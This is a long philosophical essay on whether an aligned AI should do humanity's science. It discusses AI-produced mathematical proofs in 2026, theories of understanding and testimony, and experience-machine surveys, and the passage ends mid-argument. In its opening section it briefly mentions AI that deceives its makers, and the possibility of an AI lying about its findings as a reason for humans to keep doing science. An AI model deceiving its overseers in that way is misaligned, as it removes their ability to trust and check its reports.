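# Should an Aligned AI Do Humanity's Science? Human Understanding as a Good in Itself

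## What it would mean for an aligned AI to take over science

The automation of science is the transfer of research work from people to machines. Machines took over calculation first, decades ago. AI systems now also propose hypotheses, plan experiments and write proofs, and in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for a century or more. Most writing about where this leads concerns danger, such as an AI that deceives its makers. In a smaller body of work, philosophers and scientists watching their own fields change ask whether people would still lose something that matters if a safe AI did their science and they only received the results.

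An aligned AI reliably pursues what people want or value and does not deceive them. People in this debate assume such an AI, and also assume that it is better than people at every part of research, from picking a promising idea to spotting the flaw in a result. Both assumptions are generous. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, still listed "figuring out alignment" among the jobs that AI companies have ahead of them. But granting both assumptions rules out two easy reasons for people to keep doing science, which are to check whether the AI is lying about its findings and to do the steps that people still do better. The case for human science then has to rest on something else.

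### Why alignment leaves the question open

An AI that serves human values will take over science if people would value that, and hold back if they would not. To decide, it needs to know how much people value understanding compared with, say, getting a cancer drug five years sooner. Alignment alone does not give it this information, so either someone tells the AI or it works the answer out from what people say and do.

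Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. Such an oracle would transform technology, but as scientists they "would not be satisfied with the oracle alone", because they would want to comprehend how it reached its predictions. A reader who commented on Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called the theorem "cool" but said it would not pay the bills, and wanted the same AI to get on with curing diseases and designing a fusion reactor. None of them is confused about the facts, but they differ in how much they value understanding.

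People's behavior is not a much better guide. Nearly everyone takes medicines they could not explain. This shows that sick people want a cure more than an explanation, but not whether they would mind if no one anywhere understood the medicine. A thousand people may also each reasonably ask for the answer to one problem and together bring about a world in which nobody works on such problems, though none of them asked for that. People's views may also change over time. When Aaronson's nine-year-old son heard that an AI had proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, he replied that he was not even surprised. An AI that polled people on the worth of human understanding might get different answers from those who grew up when people did the science and those who did not.

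The question is what an aligned AI ought to do, and it does not presuppose any conflict between the AI and the people it serves. If human understanding matters enough, an AI that pursued what people value would hold back from some research, or would work to explain what it found, without anyone having to restrain it.

### What happened in mathematics in 2026

In Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* Marianne Freiberger puts the turning point around the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The largest single batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in its first days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly one in eleven. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully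 solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and his colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

Each result took little effort. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of thinking per result by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), the company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

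About 42% of the problems came with a complete formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. These proofs have held up well. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved six weeks later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. In its easiest version, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n stays close to what we would expect if each whole number x above 2 independently had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, with an error never much larger than √n. One of OpenAI's October papers had already been the first to bring the error down to roughly n^(7/8). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the full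 hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Nobody had to understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true to verify this proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that volunteers certified it within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics whose wording experts had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Several separate programs then checked the file line by line. Two of them come with formal proofs that, given standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

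Nobody understood the proof. Ten days later, Pagel (2026) wrote in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human had read its 17 million lines, and that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages by Alpöge's own estimate. The volunteers who certified the proof looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Aaronson expects that work to take years, "since human mathematicians move only at biological speeds".

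In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. As of early December, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of famous problems instead and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all of them with AI, though three were not yet on the list. Any such ranking is partly a matter of taste, but two quite different lists show the same jump.

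The laboratory sciences have not moved this fast. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper from September, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point to real successes: a new antibiotic compound, the protein-structure prediction that earned a Nobel Prize in 2024, AI-designed viruses that attack bacteria, and computed predictions of millions of new crystal structures. But someone still has to make the crystals and test the drugs. They argue that as the cost of producing a hypothesis falls towards zero, the cost of physical testing does not, so testing becomes the bottleneck. A molecule that an AI proposes as a medicine must still go through clinical testing, which can last a decade, and one estimate they cite puts the full cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion. They expect progress to be "highly jagged", fastest where a computer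 can do the checking. The paper is about the economics of research and does not try to list everything AI had achieved by then. Still, an AI that does all of mathematics is a near prospect, while one that does all of biology would need a great many laboratories, as well as patients willing to take part in trials.

### Four ways of dividing the work

"AI doing science" can mean several arrangements, and arguments that tell against one of them often leave another untouched.

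1. AI carries out tasks that people choose. A biologist with a question and a plan has the AI search the literature, write the code and analyse the data.
2. AI makes the discovery, and people learn the explanation afterwards.
3. AI makes the discovery, and people only use the result.
4. AI also chooses the questions. It does the research and judges the results too, and people use what comes out. This is full automation of science.

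People give up more at each step down the list. When they learn an AI's explanation, they no longer make the discovery themselves, but they still come to understand it. When they only use the result, they lose that understanding too, though they may still decide what the AI investigates. Under full automation, they no longer decide that either.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the last arrangement in 2009, long before any machine came near it. Writing about computer simulation, he contrasted a "hybrid scenario", in which people and machines share the work of science, with an "automated scenario", in which machines do all of it. Brandon Boesch takes up the idea in his *Aeon* essay "More-than-human science". Humphreys thought science was already in the hybrid scenario, where he saw a problem in how people could evaluate methods that exceeded their own abilities. The checkers that certified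 the Riemann proof partly solve this problem, at least for mathematics, by showing people that a result is right, though not why it is right.

Whether people learn from an AI's discovery or merely use it can change after the AI makes it, even though the discovery itself stays the same. One example is the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in the October release. It implies that for a range of optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximate answer than the standard method gives is out of practical reach. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years trying to prove it. The AI's proof came with a Lean certificate, so other researchers could build on the theorem at once, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In messages that Aaronson published, she described asking another AI model to assemble claims scattered through the paper, and called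 its central construction "some alien craziness". She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. On the day of release, people could only use the result. They will come to understand it if Moshkovitz or someone else works through the proof.

How well people understand an AI's answer also depends on the form it takes. Krenn's group uses AI to design experiments in quantum optics, including some that no human physicist had been able to find, and it usually took the group weeks to understand why a design worked. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, a program that expresses its solutions as simplified graphs. In one case the physicists immediately saw why a solution worked and extended it to more complicated forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. So people can build an AI to give answers they can understand, though this takes extra design work. But this evidence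 comes from one research group reporting on its own program, in a field that suits graphs, and a 250,000-page proof may not simplify in the same way.

Tomašev and colleagues define an "AI scientist" as an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out the research with minimal human supervision. Such an agent would not necessarily amount to Humphreys's automated scenario, because it could generate every hypothesis about a disease while people still decided which disease it studied. People chose the questions behind all the 2026 results too. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems, often decades earlier, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, as Pagel describes it, the human mathematician frames the question and steers the research. Tomašev and colleagues also propose markets in which AI agents and human scientists would set research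 priorities together, which could make it hard to say who had chosen a question.

### The argument against handing over all of science

The case against full automation depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. Something has final value, or is good in itself, if it is worth having for its own sake. It has instrumental value if, like money, it is worth having for what it leads to.

With understanding taken as a grasp of how and why something is so, the argument has four premises:

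1. Human understanding is good in itself.
2. Full automation of science would greatly reduce it.
3. The gains from full automation do not outweigh that loss.
4. People can still choose otherwise.

Therefore an aligned AI should not take over all of science.

The first premise concerns final value because the familiar instrumental argument, that human understanding leads to new discoveries, fails if an aligned AI takes over science. Aaronson argues that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 results, they would use them to do new things, some of them practical, and he counts this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. But he makes an exception for anyone who is happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying too. An AI that is safe and better than people at every part of research fits that exception, because it would apply the ideas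 sooner and better than the mathematicians could. Other instrumental benefits may survive, for instance if citizens need a grasp of science to govern themselves.

The second premise is a forecast that could be about how much people understand or about what share of scientific knowledge they understand. An aligned AI might be the best teacher anyone ever had, so people could understand more than they do now. They could still understand a shrinking share of what is known if results arrive by the hundred and each takes years to digest. Someone who cares about how much people understand may find that future attractive, while someone who cares about whether humanity still comprehends its own science will see a loss in it. The premise is much easier to defend as a claim about the share.

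Judging the third premise requires comparing full automation with the other three arrangements as well as with science without AI. Understanding can be good in itself and still be a small good, and few people would put its pleasures ahead of a cure for a disease that is killing their children. But if people can have nearly all the cures while an AI explains its findings and they pick the problems, only the extra gains from full automation count in its favour, and those may be modest. They could be larger if explaining takes up much of the AI's effort or if people pick the wrong problems.

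The fourth premise is needed because it is pointless to tell people to avoid something they cannot avoid. It requires only that people have enough control over how they use AI in research for humans to keep doing some of that research, or to keep understanding it. People would not need to halt AI.

The conclusion leaves room for an AI to do most of science, and a person could accept every premise and still want AI to take over drug testing tomorrow. Rejecting a premise also does not show that full automation would be good. Someone who thinks understanding has no value of its own might still want people to choose the questions, because the answers will shape their lives.

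## Understanding compared with knowing that something is true

Full automation would leave people with the facts, so if it would also take away their understanding, understanding must be more than having the facts. Everyday speech blurs this difference because people use "understand" in several ways. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, John understands that he needs to meet Harold at 2pm, which is little more than knowing it. Understanding why a house burned down takes more, and understanding a whole subject such as chemistry takes more still. Scientists mostly want to understand why things happen and how the parts of a subject fit together.

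Understanding here means grasping how and why something is so. People show it when they can explain the thing, apply it to new cases and criticise it. Knowing that something is true requires only a true belief with good grounds, which can be somebody else's word. Understanding also comes in degrees, so a nurse and an immunologist may both understand why a vaccine works, but the immunologist much better.

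### Knowing a cause without understanding it

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm retells an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard that separates understanding from knowing that something is true. A family comes home to find that its house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the boy believes him when he says the wiring was faulty. The chief is a reliable source and used words the boy could follow, so the boy seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why his house burned down.

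Alison Hills, another philosopher, uses a moral case. Suppose eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and someone accepts both the claim and the reason from a trustworthy authority. Ask this person about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, and they may draw a blank. Hills describes what is missing as a set of abilities. Where q is the reason why p, someone who understands why p can:

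- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude that p when they learn that q;
- give q as the explanation when they learn that p;
- draw the right conclusion, and find the right explanation, in a case that is similar but not the same.

The similar cases matter most, because a person can fake the rest by memorising a sentence. The boy could repeat "faulty wiring" to anyone who asked, but he could not say whether the neighbours, whose cables are just as old, should worry.

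Mathematicians apply much the same test to each other. On a Friday night, OpenAI emailed the mathematician Will Sawin an AI's disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. By Monday, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model 'Disproved' a Famous Math Conjecture*, he had decided to write a paper that improved on the result. It is hard to see how he could have done that without understanding the proof.

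Grimm denies that understanding is anything more than knowledge. He defends the view, as old as Aristotle, that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. He thinks Pritchard and Hills underestimate what knowing a cause involves, since they treat it as accepting a sentence of the form "p because q". He gives a comparison from arithmetic. Someone who reads on a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows that this is so, and if a teacher adds that it is a necessary truth, they know that too. They still may not see that the sum could not have come out otherwise. Seeing this gives them knowledge of how the numbers are related, which no further sentence would have given them. Grimm thinks people can also know causes in this way, by grasping how a change in one thing leads to a change in another, and that whoever does so understands the effect. He also questions whether the boy knows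 as much as Pritchard allows, since a child who has no idea what faulty wiring is may not grasp the chief's sentence well enough to believe it.

Grimm accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a person can take a correct explanation on authority and still lack something. He, Pritchard and Hills disagree about whether the missing thing is a kind of knowledge, but little in the debate about AI depends on who is right.

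### What testimony can pass on

Philosophers call it testimony when someone learns that something is true because a reliable source says so. Testimony can pass on knowledge because the listener can rely on the speaker's grounds. The boy did not examine the wreckage, but he can rely on the fire chief, who did. Abilities cannot be passed on in this way. Believing a true explanation of an old case does not make someone able to judge new ones, just as believing a true description of swimming does not teach anyone to swim.

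The obvious reply is that teachers produce understanding all the time, mostly by talking. People learned nearly all the science they understand from someone else's words. The fire chief could have added that a loose connection resists the current, that the resistance makes it hot, and that the heat set fire to the dry timber beside it. A bright child who followed this might work out for himself why a plug that feels hot is a bad sign. An electrician would have needed only the words "faulty wiring", because she already knew the rest.

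So the reply is correct. The same words can give one listener only a bare fact and another an understanding of the fire, because testimony cannot produce understanding unless the listener works out how the parts connect. This is true whether the speaker is a person or an AI. An AI that explained its discoveries well could be as good a source of understanding as any teacher. If it only announced them, most people would learn facts without understanding them, as the boy did from the chief.

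### Three dimensions of understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni ask what people should protect if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are at the core tasks of science. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can come to understand things with an AI's help, and they distinguish three dimensions of understanding. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it when necessary. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

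Comprehension and critical assessment both match the ordinary idea of understanding, but a person can have one without the other. Many students can explain a textbook derivation but would not notice a mistake in the next one. Capability retention is different, because an astronomer who has retired and forgotten how to run a telescope still understands eclipses. It makes more sense as a condition for understanding to last, and Heidari and Mohseni include it in their goal of "durable" understanding that each generation passes to the next. They expect that people will often be able to comprehend what an AI has found, but they think heavy reliance on AI would more readily weaken people's ability to criticise the findings and to work without AI.

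### Understanding that a community shares

No scientist understands all of science, and often no scientist understands everything that one paper rests on. Live Science's opinion piece *AI just verified a proof* describes modern articles in pure mathematics as relying on chains of earlier results that no single person can fully take in. In *Lean*, De Moura gives the example of a group that used the proof language Lean to verify a proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, and simplified it along the way, without fully understanding it.

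Heidari and Mohseni say that a community can understand something when its members each grasp a part and depend on one another for the rest. This avoids the odd conclusion that nobody understands modern mathematics. But they heed the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. For example, nobody would say that a government department understood a complete set of correct reports that none of its staff had read. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that people grasp the subject between them, and that together they can test and dispute the community's claims.

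This gives them an answer to people who say that trusting an AI is no different from trusting a colleague. A cell biologist who uses a statistician's method relies on someone who understands it and whom others can question. If no human understands what an AI has produced, the biologist has no such person to rely on.

An AI that explained and criticised scientific claims might seem to be a member of the community, and its understanding would then be part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni count only humans because, they argue, science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it. This will not persuade someone who thinks it is enough for *something* to understand the universe. Their disagreement is about what is valuable, so a definition cannot settle it. The definition can still separate human understanding from an AI's, which adds nothing to human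 understanding until people learn from it.

### Four test cases

Heidari and Mohseni begin with an oracle that, like the one Krenn and Champion imagined, answers every question correctly but never explains why its answers are right. If asked for a vaccine against a new virus, it supplies one that works. Doctors then know by testimony that the vaccine protects people, but no one understands why, and no one could continue the oracle's work if the oracle were gone.

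Yet the oracle would not make understanding impossible. A laboratory experiment also gives a result without a reason, and scientists came to understand what they do about nature by running many experiments. A curious immunologist could ask the oracle what would happen if the dose doubled, or if the vaccine lacked one ingredient. After a thousand such answers, she might begin to see how the protection depends on each part, which is what understanding a cause requires on Grimm's account. The greater threat is probably that the oracle would leave her with no practical need to do this. She might also never understand some of its answers, however many questions she asked.

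The four-colour theorem is a real case of partial understanding. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long but finite list, and that no arrangement on the list could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours, so no such map exists. A computer did much of the checking, because there were more cases than any person could survey.

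Mathematicians then argued about whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof for themselves, and that accepting this one changed what "proof" means. Part of it rested on trust in a machine, much as a physicist's result rests on trust in the apparatus. Anyone with good reason to trust the program knows that four colours are enough. Those who studied the work also understand why the theorem follows once every arrangement on the list has passed the check. They know that every arrangement did pass, but they don't understand why. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program.

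For the Unique Games Conjecture, people did not even have the strategy. The conjecture is about systems of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Because of the Lean certificate, anyone who trusted the checker could know from the first day that the conjecture was true. But as far as Aaronson could tell, almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human.

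When Dana Moshkovitz first read the proof, she told him it was like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper used earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known results seemed to rule that out. She knew the field well enough to say what an explanation would have to cover, but she did not have one.

About three weeks later she did. By then, Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Podcast about the Topic*, she had studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. She had given two talks on it in Berkeley and was about to repeat them in Texas, where she promised to present her "mental map" of the proof. The new idea on this map is a code, which expands a short answer into a long table that a test can spot-check. The test has to accept almost every table that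 correctly encodes an answer and reject tables that don't.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new techniques in the October release, explains more clearly why the idea worked. Researchers had proposed more complicated tests in 2018 but could not fit them into the rest of the argument. The AI kept the test simple and changed the random noise in it. The new noise rarely disturbs an honest table, but any table that passes must be simple enough for an existing theorem to handle. Someone who can explain this knows why the proof succeeds where earlier attempts failed, which they would not learn from checking the proof line by line.

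Aaronson thinks that Moshkovitz now probably understands the proof as well as anyone does. He is her husband, but she has given two talks to specialists, which are a fair public test of her understanding. It helped that these people had already been working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard in September that he should publish any results of his own right away. A few specialists therefore understand the proof, and other computer scientists know that the conjecture is true and could learn why. It is too early to tell how far the new technique will extend to other problems, though Moshkovitz has identified two ingredients that she thinks are interesting in their own right.

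Some truths may be too complex for any human mind, but the length of a proof is a poor sign of this. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and specialists understand it. In 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude write a complete formal proof of the same theorem, and the version checked in August was about 13 million lines long. The two lengths are not strictly comparable, since Wiles could cite earlier work that the formal proof had to spell out. The Riemann proof, at 17.4 million lines, is not so much longer than the formal Fermat proof that its length alone makes it too complex for people to understand.

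Suppose, though, that a theorem holds only because a million unrelated cases all happen to work out, and that a computer has checked them, so everyone knows the theorem is true. A thousand mathematicians could take a thousand cases each, so that every case had someone who grasped it. Boyd's warning would not apply, because each member would grasp something. But if nobody could see how the cases fitted together, nobody could say why the theorem holds, and it would be a stretch to say that the community understood it. If even the links between the cases are too complex for people to follow, nobody will ever understand why the theorem holds.

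People would lose no understanding by leaving an AI a truth they could never have understood, so an argument from lost understanding can count only truths they could have understood. Those are hard to identify in advance. The Unique Games proof looked alien in early October, but by the end of the month Moshkovitz was explaining it at a whiteboard.

### Whether an unexplained result is progress

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On his view, a correct and well-supported result is progress even if nobody can explain it, so the October release would be one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics. Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when understanding increases, which happens when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and call a correct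 result that nobody can explain *potential* progress. Such a result advances human understanding once people can explain it, criticise it and build on it.

Bird's view has trouble with trivial knowledge. Carefully counting the grains of sand on a beach adds to knowledge, but hardly anyone would call it an advance. Bird could answer that it is a tiny advance. Dellsén's view seems to have trouble with medicine. Doctors know that lithium works without fully understanding how, and it would be strange to say that psychiatry made no progress when they discovered that it works.

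Dellsén's definition allows for more progress here than the phrase "potential progress" suggests, because it covers prediction as well as explanation. A doctor who knows that lithium works can predict what will happen to patients who take it, and a programmer who has heard only that the Unique Games Conjecture is true can predict that a search for certain better algorithms will fail. An unexplained result can therefore be real progress on Dellsén's definition, so long as scientists grasp how to predict more with it. He and Bird disagree more sharply about the oracle, whose users have to ask for every prediction and never grasp how to make one. Bird would count the accumulating knowledge as progress, while Dellsén would see very little progress.

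This dispute is partly about what "progress" means. Bird can agree that nobody understands the oracle's vaccine, and he can regret it. Neither account of progress settles whether understanding is worth having for its own sake.

### From verified to understood findings

Many mathematicians would side with Dellsén, at least about their own subject. In a 1994 essay, the geometer William Thurston argued that the point of mathematics is for people to understand it, and that proofs are a means to that end. He thought people were unhappy with the proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and that few had really doubted it. Early in his own career, Thurston had produced results faster than he explained them. He proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast and in such a forbidding style that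 other mathematicians began to leave the field, although plenty of work remained. But Thurston was describing what mathematicians want from a proof, and an engineer who needs the theorem may want only to know that it is true.

Heidari and Mohseni use the same contrast to keep records of findings. A verified finding is a claim that someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. Even a formal proof is not an absolute guarantee, because people still have to trust the checker and the wording of the formal statement. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The Riemann hypothesis is so far only a verified finding. The Unique Games Conjecture was verified on 6 October, and by November it was arguably understood as well. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases took a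 similar view of the whole October collection, calling it "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

The same change can happen within a single paper. ChatGPT supplied the proof of one theorem in *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026). The human authors found the proof "not readily understandable", so they restructured and rewrote it before publishing it under their own names.

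Heidari and Mohseni want papers that report an AI's result to state whether any human can explain why it holds. They also want any argument that relies on an unexplained finding to say so, because otherwise such findings would spread through the literature as if people understood them. It will not always be easy to decide which label applies. Four specialists who understand a proof may be enough in a small field, but if two of them retire and nobody replaces them, it is unclear when the label should change. The labels also depend on scientists being able to tell whether they understand something.

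### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understood more than they did. A scientist might mistake an AI's explanation for her own understanding of the subject, or think she was exploring every promising hypothesis when she was exploring only those that suited the tools. Messeri and Crockett also worried that whole fields would settle on the same few methods, which would make such mistakes harder to notice.

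Studies that Heidari and Mohseni cite support parts of this. In one experiment, people who learned a new programming library with an AI's help later did worse on conceptual understanding and on finding bugs, without having saved significant time. Other research found that AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike, and that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science. Heidari and Mohseni note that the narrowing is evidence about present tools, and that a better system might deliberately vary its suggestions. These findings also concern what people learned and worked on, not whether they overestimated their understanding. To show an illusion of understanding, a study would have to compare how well scientists think they understand something with how well they do.

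The paper was so badly written that Moshkovitz could not help noticing, on her first reading, how little of it made sense. An AI that explained everything smoothly would be a better teacher, but its readers would lose that warning that they had not understood. They could check themselves against Hills's list by trying a case the AI had not covered, without its help. Heidari and Mohseni similarly recommend that examiners and reviewers of research care less about whether a scientist used AI than about whether she can answer for the work without it.

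## Whether human understanding is good in itself

An aligned AI that did research better than people would take over most of what human understanding is used for. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why understanding would still matter: it is valuable in its own right, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society without it cannot govern itself. They accept that the second reason would be weaker if people solved alignment and could verify that they had, but they think the other two would be as strong as before.

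"Should an Aligned AI Do Humanity's Science?" relies on the philosophers Duncan Pritchard and Jonathan Kvanvig, in a single sentence, for the claim that understanding is valuable in its own right. Much of the paper's argument depends on that sentence, and some of the arguments behind it are better than others.

### Two worlds that differ only in understanding

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross asked his readers to imagine two universes with equal virtue and equal pleasure, but in one of them people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross did not see how anyone could doubt that the universe with more understanding was better. This is an isolation test, a comparison of two cases that differ in only one feature.

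The test is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose that two worlds have the same medicines, the same comfort and the same amount of pleasure, all supplied by an AI that never fails. In one world people grasp why the medicines work and why the stars shine. In the other they get correct answers without explanations, and they make up for the missing pleasure of insight with, say, more music. The argument has three premises:

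1. The two worlds are equal in health, comfort, pleasure and everything else that understanding leads to.
2. The world in which people understand is better.
3. Only their understanding could make it better.

Therefore understanding has final value.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which is an intuition about a case that is hard to imagine accurately. A reader who pictures the world without explanations will probably picture its people as a little bored or helpless, even though they are described as neither.

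Isolation tests also face what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the "freebie problem", which is that people can choose the extra good without giving anything up. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the world with understanding, because there is a 5% chance that it is better and no chance that it is worse. So a preference for that world shows only that people do not rule out the value of understanding. A test of whether they really value it would have to make the world with understanding worse in some other way. If the people in that world also had slightly more toothache, a reader who still preferred it would be giving something up for understanding, and the amount of toothache the reader would accept would roughly measure how much they valued it.

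### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, users forget that they plugged in, and friendly aliens offer everyone a machine, so nobody needs to stay behind to look after other people. Nozick still expected most people to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

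Philosophers long treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But most people's preference for reality does not prove that reality is good in itself, since most people could be mistaken. The argument is more plausible as an inference to the best explanation, on which reality matters to so many people because it is valuable. The strength of this inference depends on what else could explain their preference.

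One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested it by asking students whether they would unplug if they learned that they had spent their whole lives in a machine. According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, each version of the question went to 24 students. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, nearly all the students offered the life in Monaco should have chosen to unplug, but only half did. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours status quo bias as an explanation and adds that people are averse to risk.

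A weakness of De Brigard's design is that the machine is now the status quo, so the same bias favours staying in it. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he describes giving first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. In the scenario he considered least biased, students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there than outside. A small majority thought he should choose the machine.

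This was about 40 percentage points higher than the share who chose Nozick's original machine for themselves. Splitting Boris's past evenly accounted for only 12 of those points. Choosing for a stranger, which may also weaken status quo bias, accounted for another 12, and tidying up distracting details accounted for the remaining 16. So the bias is probably real, but it does not explain the whole difference.

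Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's life in the machine is also much more pleasant. Students could have believed that reality is good in itself but that so much extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland therefore gave 81 online participants a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and nearly all chose the real life for him.

Weijers questioned how much people's answers reflected a concern for reality. In 2018 he offered one group of online participants a machine for one person, with simulated copies of their favourite people inside. He told another group that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own. Far more people in the second group accepted.

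| What participants had to choose | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for themselves (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine for a real prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Leave the machine for real wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris's future, with the machine more pleasant (Weijers) | about 80 students | 45% |
| Boris's future, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 people online | 90% |
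| A machine for one, with family and friends staying outside (Weijers) | 140 people online | 58% |
| A machine for one, with family and friends already in theirs (Weijers) | 101 people online | 32% |

Rowland's result is the most favourable to Nozick, but making the two lives equally happy brings back the freebie problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also faults the survey for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

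Weijers's later surveys are harder to reconcile with Nozick's argument. *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) suggests that people mostly want to keep their relationships, or at least the experience of them. That need not be a bias and is a sensible reason to refuse the experience machine, but it has little to do with whether reality is good in itself.

The thought experiment has even less to do with understanding. People in the machine have false beliefs about their lives, whereas people who rely on an oracle have true beliefs and real friends, and lack only the explanations. Someone in the machine might even understand a great deal. A mathematician who worked through a correct proof there would understand a real theorem, even though the blackboard was an illusion. So the thought experiment supports the value of understanding only indirectly, by making it more plausible that something other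 than pleasure is good for people. Judging by the survey evidence, this support is modest.

### Pritchard and Kvanvig on why understanding is valuable

Pritchard tries to explain *why* understanding would be good in itself. He has defended the explanation in several works, including *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). It comes down to two premises:

1. Achievements have final value.
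2. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.

Therefore understanding has final value.

An achievement here is a success that comes from a person's ability and either overcomes a serious obstacle or takes a high level of skill. Picking up a mug of tea does not qualify. In support of the first premise, Pritchard asks people to imagine that they could reach some goal either through their own ability or in some other way, with the same advantages and disadvantages either way. He thinks they would prefer to use their own ability and would be right to. This is another isolation test, and choosing the achievement again requires giving up nothing. In support of the second premise, he points to cases like that of the boy and the fire chief. The boy learned the cause of the fire without effort but did not understand it, which suggests that understanding takes effort.

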